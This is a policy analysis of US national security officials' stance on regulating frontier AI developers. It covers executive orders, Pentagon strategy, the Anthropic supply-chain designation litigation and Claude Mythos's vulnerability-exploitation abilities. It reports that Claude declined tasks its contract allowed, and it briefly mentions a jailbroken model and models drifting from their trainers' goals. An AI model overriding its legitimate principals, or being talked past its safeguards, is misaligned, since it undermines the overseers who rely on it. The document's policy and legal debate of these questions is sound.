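# Should national security officials oppose regulation of frontier AI developers?

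## The officials, the developers and the kinds of government control

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of them American. Since 2023 the United States government has changed its position more than once on how far to regulate these companies, and national security officials disagree about it. Some argue that rules would slow American developers down and let China overtake them. Others argue that a government that cannot examine a powerful model before its release is vulnerable to whoever uses it next. In 2026 the two sides clashed over particular models, contracts and orders, mostly in Washington.

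Many national security officials work in the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. It buys AI for the armed forces. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, is wary of new rules. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, breaks into foreign networks and helps defend the government's most sensitive ones. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the National Cyber Director advises the president on defending the country's networks.

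Treasury and Commerce officials also act on security grounds, although their departments' main job is the economy. Banks run on software, so a model that finds flaws faster than engineers can fix them threatens banks directly. For that reason, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Commerce enforces controls on technology exports and houses the centre that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). The centre's tasks include unclassified evaluations of what AI could do in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to a hearing charter from the House Science Committee (2026). The NSA handles classified measurement of cyber capabilities.

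### Customer, regulator and protector

A government can deal with a developer as a customer that buys its models, a regulator that sets conditions on how it builds or releases them, or a protector that keeps its secrets out of hostile hands. The most important of these secrets are a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The same officials often hold more than one of these roles. For example, three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it told the security agencies to give their staff the most advanced models and to help the industry secure its data centres.

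The Pentagon wants speed because it plans to swap in each new model as soon as a company sells it. In a memorandum signed in January 2026, the Secretary of Defense demanded systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity" (Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*). Every week that a review adds delays that replacement. A regulator worries that the review will be too short, because testers might find in the sixth week a flaw they missed in the second, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The Congressional Research Service lists a review too short to identify the risks as one way the June order could fail.

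This conflict is less serious than it first looks. A government buyer can have a model while government testers are still working on it, so holding back public release need not delay military use. It does delay sales, and perhaps the money they would provide for the next model. Government customers also want more than speed. NSPM-11 requires the systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and somebody has to test for those qualities.

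The roles do conflict, though, as they did over Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1. Within a month the contractors learned they could disregard the instruction for now. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials had argued that without Mythos they would find it far harder to patch the Pentagon's own systems. In the spring the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials gave a security reason but also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve its government users, which the company denied. In that second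 concern the government was acting as a customer, and an outsider cannot tell how much it influenced the decision.

### Seven forms of control

"Regulation" covers measures that have little in common. For the argument about China, the relevant difference between them is which part of a developer's work each can delay.

**Published safety frameworks.** The law requires a developer to publish a document stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Writing the document takes staff time but doesn't delay a release unless the document itself commits the company to wait. Such a framework may still have some force. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that some officials, including Scott Kupor, co-chair of the White House task force on advanced AI, think outside audits and reports to company boards carry consequences under securities law that rival ordinary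 government oversight.

**Incident reports.** The developer must tell the government within a fixed time when something has gone wrong. Because this duty begins after the incident, it cannot delay a release, but it can briefly take engineers away from fixing the problem.

**Voluntary testing.** Under a voluntary framework, a developer may submit a model for pre-deployment review, in which the government or an outside body examines it before release, but breaks no law by declining. If the developer chooses to wait for the review, the release is delayed by the time the review takes. How free the developer is to decline depends on what happens to companies that do. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the June order does not address this, so agencies have room to create their own incentives. Another law firm, Lathrop GPM, told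 clients that the classified benchmarks and early-access windows may become expectations that companies have to meet in practice. A developer that hopes for defence contracts also has a reason to take part.

**Mandatory testing** requires the developer to hand over its model for testing before release, but lets it release the model whatever the testers find. Testing delays the release, and the delay is longer if the government has too few testers. The Congressional Research Service's example is the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

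Under **licensing**, developers may not release a model without government permission. The delay has no natural limit, because an official can refuse or not answer. A licensing law's clause on what happens if officials miss the deadline therefore matters as much as the deadline itself. The June order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and Maynard Nexsen's *White House Unveils Executive Order Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes that clause as a possible attempt to close off a licensing regime in advance.

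**Emergency orders** use powers officials already hold, such as export controls, against a particular model once a danger has come to light. They don't delay other developers, but the company that made the model can lose a product already on sale with almost no notice. According to Michael's account in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model that someone had jailbroken (talked past its safeguards).

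**A ban** is a law that forbids building or releasing a whole class of systems. It delays every system in that class while it is in force, but only in the countries that adopt it.

This list is ordered by legal force, which does not always match the burden on the developer. A company can plan around a thirty-day test it knows is coming, but not around an order that arrives without warning and cuts off customers who have built products on the model. An official who opposes mandatory testing on the grounds that emergency powers are enough is still accepting delays, though rare and sudden ones instead of regular and foreseeable ones. Which approach slows developers less depends on how often emergencies occur.

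### Federal policy from 2023 to December 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, its main provision for developers, required companies building the largest models to report to the Commerce Department on an ongoing basis (Federal Register, 2023). They had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. Until the government wrote guidance on such testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests a company had run on help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.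 Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

Biden relied mainly on the Defense Production Act for legal authority. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes it as a Korean War-era law that lets the president speed up deliveries for national defence. This choice matters to the later debate because a president claimed the power to demand safety information from developers without a new statute.

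Section 4.2 of the order set no deadline before release for companies to share test results, and it gave no official the power to hold a model back. People often remember it as stricter than that. Platformer, for example, describes the order as telling companies to test their models and share the results before release. In the terms used above, it fell between incident reports and mandatory testing. Critics could point to another part of the order, where Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so stricter rules were at least under study.

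Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and required officials to find and undo agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

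Vice President JD Vance presented the new position at a summit in Paris on February 11, saying that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). That line became famous, but another of his arguments has lasted longer among officials. He warned that the loudest calls for safety rules often come from companies that already lead the market, and said a government should ask whom such rules would serve (Vance, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*). He also promised to guard American AI and chips against theft and misuse, which is the protector's role, and said he was not dismissing every safety concern.

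The action plan of July 2025 opposed heavy regulation of AI companies but supported government testing of their models. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition of the plan annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, shows how closely the two positions were combined. The plan called for companies to be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and described Biden's order as foreshadowing an onerous regime. It also called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for the government to be ready to respond to AI incidents. According to the plan, because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On that view, testing is a kind of intelligence gathering and has little to do with protecting consumers. Caleb Withers, one of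 the annotators, noted that until the plan came out it was unclear whether the testing centre would survive the change of president.

After Congress removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill, Trump tried to achieve part of the same result on December 11 through Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state regimes. The Attorney General was to set up a task force to sue over state laws that conflicted with this policy, and states with laws that Commerce judged onerous stood to lose some federal broadband money. Trump complained that state laws formed a patchwork, pushed ideological bias into models and reached beyond state borders, but not that safety tests took too long. He also had the Federal Communications Commission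 consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would be a light form of regulation. The order could not strike down state laws by itself, and Lathrop GPM advised that they bind companies until a court or Congress decides otherwise.

At the end of 2025, no federal rule required frontier developers to show the government anything before releasing a model. But the administration had promised to test frontier models with the companies' consent.

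### Two positions and four questions

The case against regulation starts with America's short lead over China. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House until the spring of 2026, put it at six to nine months in Moriarty (2026), *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. If he is right, a rule that delays every American developer by a few weeks per model would use up scarce time without slowing Chinese developers. Kupor argues that the rules would also be bad because they would freeze "a static set of knowledge" about a technology that changes by the month. Opponents add that the president can act the same day if a real danger appears.

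The same figure can also support the case for regulation. If American models acquire dangerous abilities six to nine months before Chinese ones, the United States has that long to find and fix the vulnerabilities those abilities expose. The lead helps defence only if somebody uses it this way, which requires examining the models early. Rapid AI development may also depend on such examination. Janet Egan, another of the CNAS annotators, recalled that a couple of major accidents undid decades of progress in nuclear energy, and warned that a large AI incident could stall the AI industry in the same way.

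I think it would be wrong to read this as a quarrel between people who fear the models and people who do not.

Michael himself said in June 2026 that companies have a duty to safeguard their models and that he was concerned about the models being weaponised (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Inside the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged some oversight while Sacks and Michael have resisted it, though all three want to beat China. Much of their disagreement is about four factual questions.

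*How much delay does review cause?* The delay is at most the length of the review. If testers work while the company finishes its own checks, the release date may not move at all. If it does move, the developer can keep training its next model, so a month's wait for customers is not a month lost in research. Repeated delays erode a six-month lead only if each one postpones the start of the next stage of work. Release and testing dates can answer much of this question.

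Government review of frontier models is worthwhile if testers find flaws that the developer missed, early enough for someone to fix them. A voluntary scheme could fall short if the review is too brief. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers may decline to take part, or the criteria may cover too few models. It also raises a risk that supporters of review seldom mention, which is that a government collecting sensitive details about every leading model creates a target for spies.

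Michael thinks existing executive powers suffice. He cites export controls, with the old limits on encryption exports as a precedent, and enforcement by the Justice Department. In The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he promises to use such tools on companies that do not cooperate. But these are mostly powers to stop something, and officials must know a model is dangerous before they can stop it. In Michael's own example, the government acted only after it found out about the jailbreak. The nearest precedent for using existing powers to obtain such information is Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, which produced the reporting rule that Trump revoked.

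Some critics of regulation fear that AI companies would capture a regulator, so that it served their interests instead of the public's, and others fear that politicians would. Sacks has accused AI companies of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and Michael suspects that firms asking the government to restrain them want to keep rivals from getting there first. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one, but it is a stronger objection to licensing than to a reporting duty that applies only to the largest models. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports other critics' worry that the White House would use licences to block models it considers "woke", or to extract favours from companies. The danger of political capture grows with the discretion officials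 have, and an emergency order gives them far more than a published test with a deadline does. This is a problem for anyone who opposes a regulator for fear of capture but would rely on emergency orders instead.

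## The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

Military officials want speed because they expect armed forces that adopt new AI quickly to beat those that adopt it slowly, a separate concern from Sacks's worry about the commercial lead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this case in a January 9 memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He told them to build an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to start with. In Swarm Forge, for example, elite units and technologists would try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Agent Network would develop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to help plan and run battles. GenAI.mil would give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

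Seven weeks later Hegseth announced that Anthropic, one of the department's AI suppliers, was a risk to national security. The dispute was over a clause that he had used the same memorandum to require in every AI contract.

### The argument for speed

Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He assumed the race rather than arguing for it, but other passages suggest why he expected speed to decide it. He listed America's advantages as computing power, inventive companies, deep capital markets and two decades of combat data. Commercial models improve so fast that an army still using last year's models gets little from those advantages. He referred to "adversaries" but never named China, at least in the unclassified text.

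Hegseth wrote that the department should treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the researchers' word for getting a model to do what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk and made no exception for particular uses. His judgment is reasonable for office work, where a clerk can correct a bad summary and a year without useful software is a real loss. It is much harder to defend for a system that picks targets. The measurements he chose also favor speed over reliability. He asked for monthly figures on how fast each project deploys and tied future funding to how much people use a system and how it affects the mission, but he did not ask for a separate count of its mistakes.

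The memorandum also requires the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, to arrange with vendors to field the newest models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this a primary criterion for buying models in future.

His instructions on testing are ambiguous. He ordered the department to eliminate "blockers", in a list that includes data sharing, test and evaluation, certification, hiring, and authorisations to operate (the approvals a system needs to run on a military network). He could have meant obstacles that slow testing or testing itself. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. He also told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into statute. But he did not abolish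 testing, and the department continued to evaluate new models before using them.

Near the end of the strategy, under a heading that dismisses "utopian idealism", Hegseth wrote that the department must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wanted benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, so that the department would not buy models with what he called ideological tuning.

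### Military adoption and the regulation of developers

Nearly all of this concerns the Pentagon's own conduct. A law that made developers publish safety frameworks or report incidents would not slow a hiring plan, a data catalogue or a network approval. Hegseth did not ask Congress or a civilian agency in the memorandum to refrain from regulating developers.

The Pentagon could still meet its 30-day target under a pre-deployment review, because Hegseth counted the days from public release. If government testers held a model for six weeks first, the count would start six weeks later. The target might even be easier to meet, because some of the security evidence that the Pentagon's own officials need would already exist on release day. The forces would still get the model later than they otherwise might, unless they had access during the review. But Hegseth complained about models that are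 "months or years old", and a review would have to run very long, or have a long queue, to cause delays that long.

The memorandum supports a case against regulation only if one also assumes that rules would slow AI companies enough to eventually hold back the armed forces. Hegseth described the military race as fuelled by commercial innovation, so this may be true. But it depends on how much delay the rules would cause, and he offered no evidence on that.

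The two orders that affect developers directly, on lawful use and objectivity, both increase the government's control over them. A company that wants defence business must rewrite its usage policy and may have to change how it trains its model. A buyer can set such terms, and a company can decline them, as Anthropic did in February.

### Unreliable systems and the 2027 defence bill

Hegseth presented speed and alignment as a trade-off. One reply is that an unreliable system is a poor weapon however early it arrives, because commanders who cannot predict what it will do will either use it less or add checks. Trump's own June memorandum, NSPM-11, requires systems to be reliable and controllable, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's statement. Undisputed facts in the Anthropic litigation also support that reply. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions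 for Summary Judgment* (2026), large language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and the risk grows when they act with little human supervision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude, the company's model, could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could select and attack a target without a person deciding. His evidence came from the company's own training and testing, so outsiders have to take some of it on trust. His objection was based on Claude's reliability in early 2026 and weakens as models improve, so it does not rule out autonomous weapons permanently.

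Another reply is that Congress can make safeguards last longer than the department can. The Barrier Removal Board can waive anything that is not in statute, so a safeguard that exists only as department policy lasts only as long as the board chooses not to waive it. Congress can put safeguards into statute through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the 2027 act. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged Congress to enact such rules and called for provisions requiring the department to protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI.

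None of this was law by mid-October. The full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. Kupor's complaint that rules freeze a static set of knowledge also applies to limits on military use, since a restriction written for this year's models may be wrong for those of 2028. The complaint has less force here than elsewhere, because Congress can revise the limit in each year's defence act.

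### The talks with Anthropic

Until 2026 Anthropic was a favoured supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months, then cleared it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts come from the Northern District of California order, which also records that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk in the company before March 2026.

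Anthropic's use restrictions were in force throughout that time. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or switch the model off. A second kind of limit, which later mattered a great deal in court, is that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles, so it may decline a task that the contract allows.

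In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and domestic surveillance. Amodei's main argument on surveillance was about the law rather than AI's reliability. He said AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address, so allowing all lawful uses would permit too much. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

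Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, described growing alarm at how much the department depended on a single company's goodwill. He said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their red lines. He called this an "approval role" in military operations. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

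The evidence for the second episode is thin. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found nothing in the government's record to show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before it acted that the company had no objection. But there are other grounds for the worry about dependence. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he gave departments like the Pentagon six months to do so. A customer that needs that long to remove a product is in a weak position if the supplier refuses a request.

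Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable, and said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since designating the company a supply-chain risk implies that it endangers the armed forces, while compelling it to supply Claude implies that they need it.

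Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department asked for. The next afternoon Trump, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

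Michael's four-page justification is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth used two laws at once. The older one, Section 3252 of Title 10, lets him keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets him act on the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. Cases under the 2018 law go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two challenges on March 9, on opposite sides of the country.

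The early rulings were mixed. On March 26, Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case history from Clearinghouse, a project that tracks litigation.

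Lin gave her final ruling on August 27. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. That left only officials' distrust of the company. In her Northern District of California order, Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's "very close" email, and the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos as things no one who truly feared sabotage would have done. She also held that Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

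Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sided with the Pentagon, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the administration did not entirely agree about the company.

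On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk of the kind the 2018 law covers. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He did not require evidence of bad motives, because the definition, as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a clean break, because examining every contractor's every use of Claude would have brought delay and expense.

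Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" together with nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will know that refusing the secretary's demands could bring the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, likewise argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary. He argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that Congress's own words describe different threats from the one Hegseth invoked.

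The two rulings conflict only in part. They interpret different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower one, but the courts disagree about process and motive. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to respond before officials acted, and that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping that step. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to hear the company afterwards. On motive, Lin found that officials acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that they acted because it refused a contract term. Michael's memorandum gives some support to both findings. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Trump and Hegseth also complained about arrogance and ideology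 in their posts, which makes Lin's finding hard to dismiss.

They also emphasise different technical facts, and both are right. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The majority considered the next model, which Anthropic will have trained as it sees fit. The department will want that model because it cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". Hegseth's 30-day target makes the majority's concern more serious, because a department that replaces its models as fast as companies release them accepts the developer's training choices with each new model and has little time to check them.

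Testing is the obvious remedy. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and that the government never explained why those tests would miss hidden biases or drift. Such tests cannot prove that a model will never refuse an order, but Michael wanted to know what an opaque model might do before relying on it, and supporters of pre-deployment review want the same thing. Yet Hegseth had listed test and evaluation as a blocker two months earlier.

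On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, but the one under Section 3252 does not. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic was barred from the Pentagon's supply chain, even though the NSA, which is part of the department, had been using Mythos since the spring.

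### Who decides how the military uses a model

Hegseth held that elected leaders decide how the armed forces fight, and he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei had stated much the same general principle the day before. He and Hegseth disagreed about whether a company may sell a product on the condition that the buyer not use it in certain ways.

The Pentagon's better argument is that it cannot easily change suppliers when it objects to one's conditions. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, which would be enough in an ordinary market, but few companies make frontier models, and removing one from military systems takes months. A supplier's condition can therefore work as a veto even if nobody intends it as one. A private company's judgment about what is too dangerous, however sincere, has no democratic authority, and voters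 cannot remove the company's directors.

Anthropic held that a supplier may refuse uses that it believes its product cannot perform safely, or that would harm democratic rights. Engineers in other industries refuse to certify equipment beyond its limits, and a customer's legal right to use it that way does not make it safe. This comparison supports the restriction on autonomous weapons more clearly than the one on mass surveillance, because a model might be quite good at surveillance. In that case the objection is political, and Congress is the better place to settle it.

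An "any lawful use" clause could help Congress limit the Pentagon's use of AI, because it leaves the limits to the law. If Congress restricted autonomous weapons or the domestic use of AI surveillance, the restriction would apply under every contract containing the clause, regardless of the company. The Pentagon would keep its principle that elected officials decide, and Anthropic would get limits that do not depend on its own bargaining power. Until Congress acts, the clause lets the department use AI in any way that older laws do not prohibit.

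The most useful evidence for the wider question of regulation is the set of powers officials were ready to use. Michael has resisted outside oversight of AI companies, yet he wrote the case for excluding one of them from defence work. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel a developer to supply its model on his terms. Biden had used the same law to make developers report their test results, a much lighter requirement. Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars if they took full effect. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported in September that the company was already claiming losses on that scale.

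An official can hold both positions without contradiction, because someone who wants the government to get the best models quickly and use them freely may see a safety law and a supplier's red line as the same kind of obstacle. But that official cannot also argue that developers do best when the government leaves them alone. Not all security professionals share this view. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former defence secretary Leon Panetta filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while Thayer was the only outside party to file one for the Pentagon.

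Securing this control also took the Pentagon time and caused disruption that no regulator had asked for. Within 180 days, its offices had to remove a model they had been using for two years, and contractors that had built Claude into their products had to re-engineer them. Trade associations told Lin's court that contracts had been terminated and workflows disrupted.

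## The June 2026 executive order on voluntary review before release

While two courts were considering the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, other officials were deciding what to do about the company's newest model. They settled on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, developers can choose whether to show the government a very capable model before any other outsider receives it. Even this took two attempts, because Trump withdrew the first version hours before he was due to sign it.

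### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks that were unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

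Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder than finding the flaw, and Anthropic's models abruptly got better at it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on the Firefox browser, using flaws that a newer version had already fixed. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to produce an attack overnight and had a complete one the next morning.

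Anthropic's model gained this ability from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for it, so other developers were likely to reach it soon whether or not they wanted to. By late May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

Most of the early evidence came from Anthropic's descriptions of its own model, and the company could publish few details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. The British government's AI Security Institute then tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up over earlier frontier models. The model took over an entire simulated company network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise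 networks end-to-end*, though nobody was defending that network. Officials therefore had good reason to worry about poorly defended systems, but they had weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before similar models spread. Trump's order later adopted the same design but gave the government access first.

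### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary scheme

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Ten days later, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met with Dario Amodei. Mythos was only one reason for the policy change. Officials were also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of models for government use, and a source told Axios, in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), that this work predated Mythos. Some officials also feared AI-enabled cyberattacks before the November midterm elections.

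On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would require companies to prove new models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market until it accepts the evidence, so Hassett was describing licensing. Wiles answered on X that the administration was not in the business of "picking winners and losers". *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some officials instead wanted to require developers to submit models for review if they wanted government contracts.

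Bessent, Wiles and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, pressed for voluntary review of new models before release. But *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were competing to run the reviews. Commerce had the testing centre, CAISI, but its staff did not necessarily have the classified information or advanced hacking expertise that the security agencies had.

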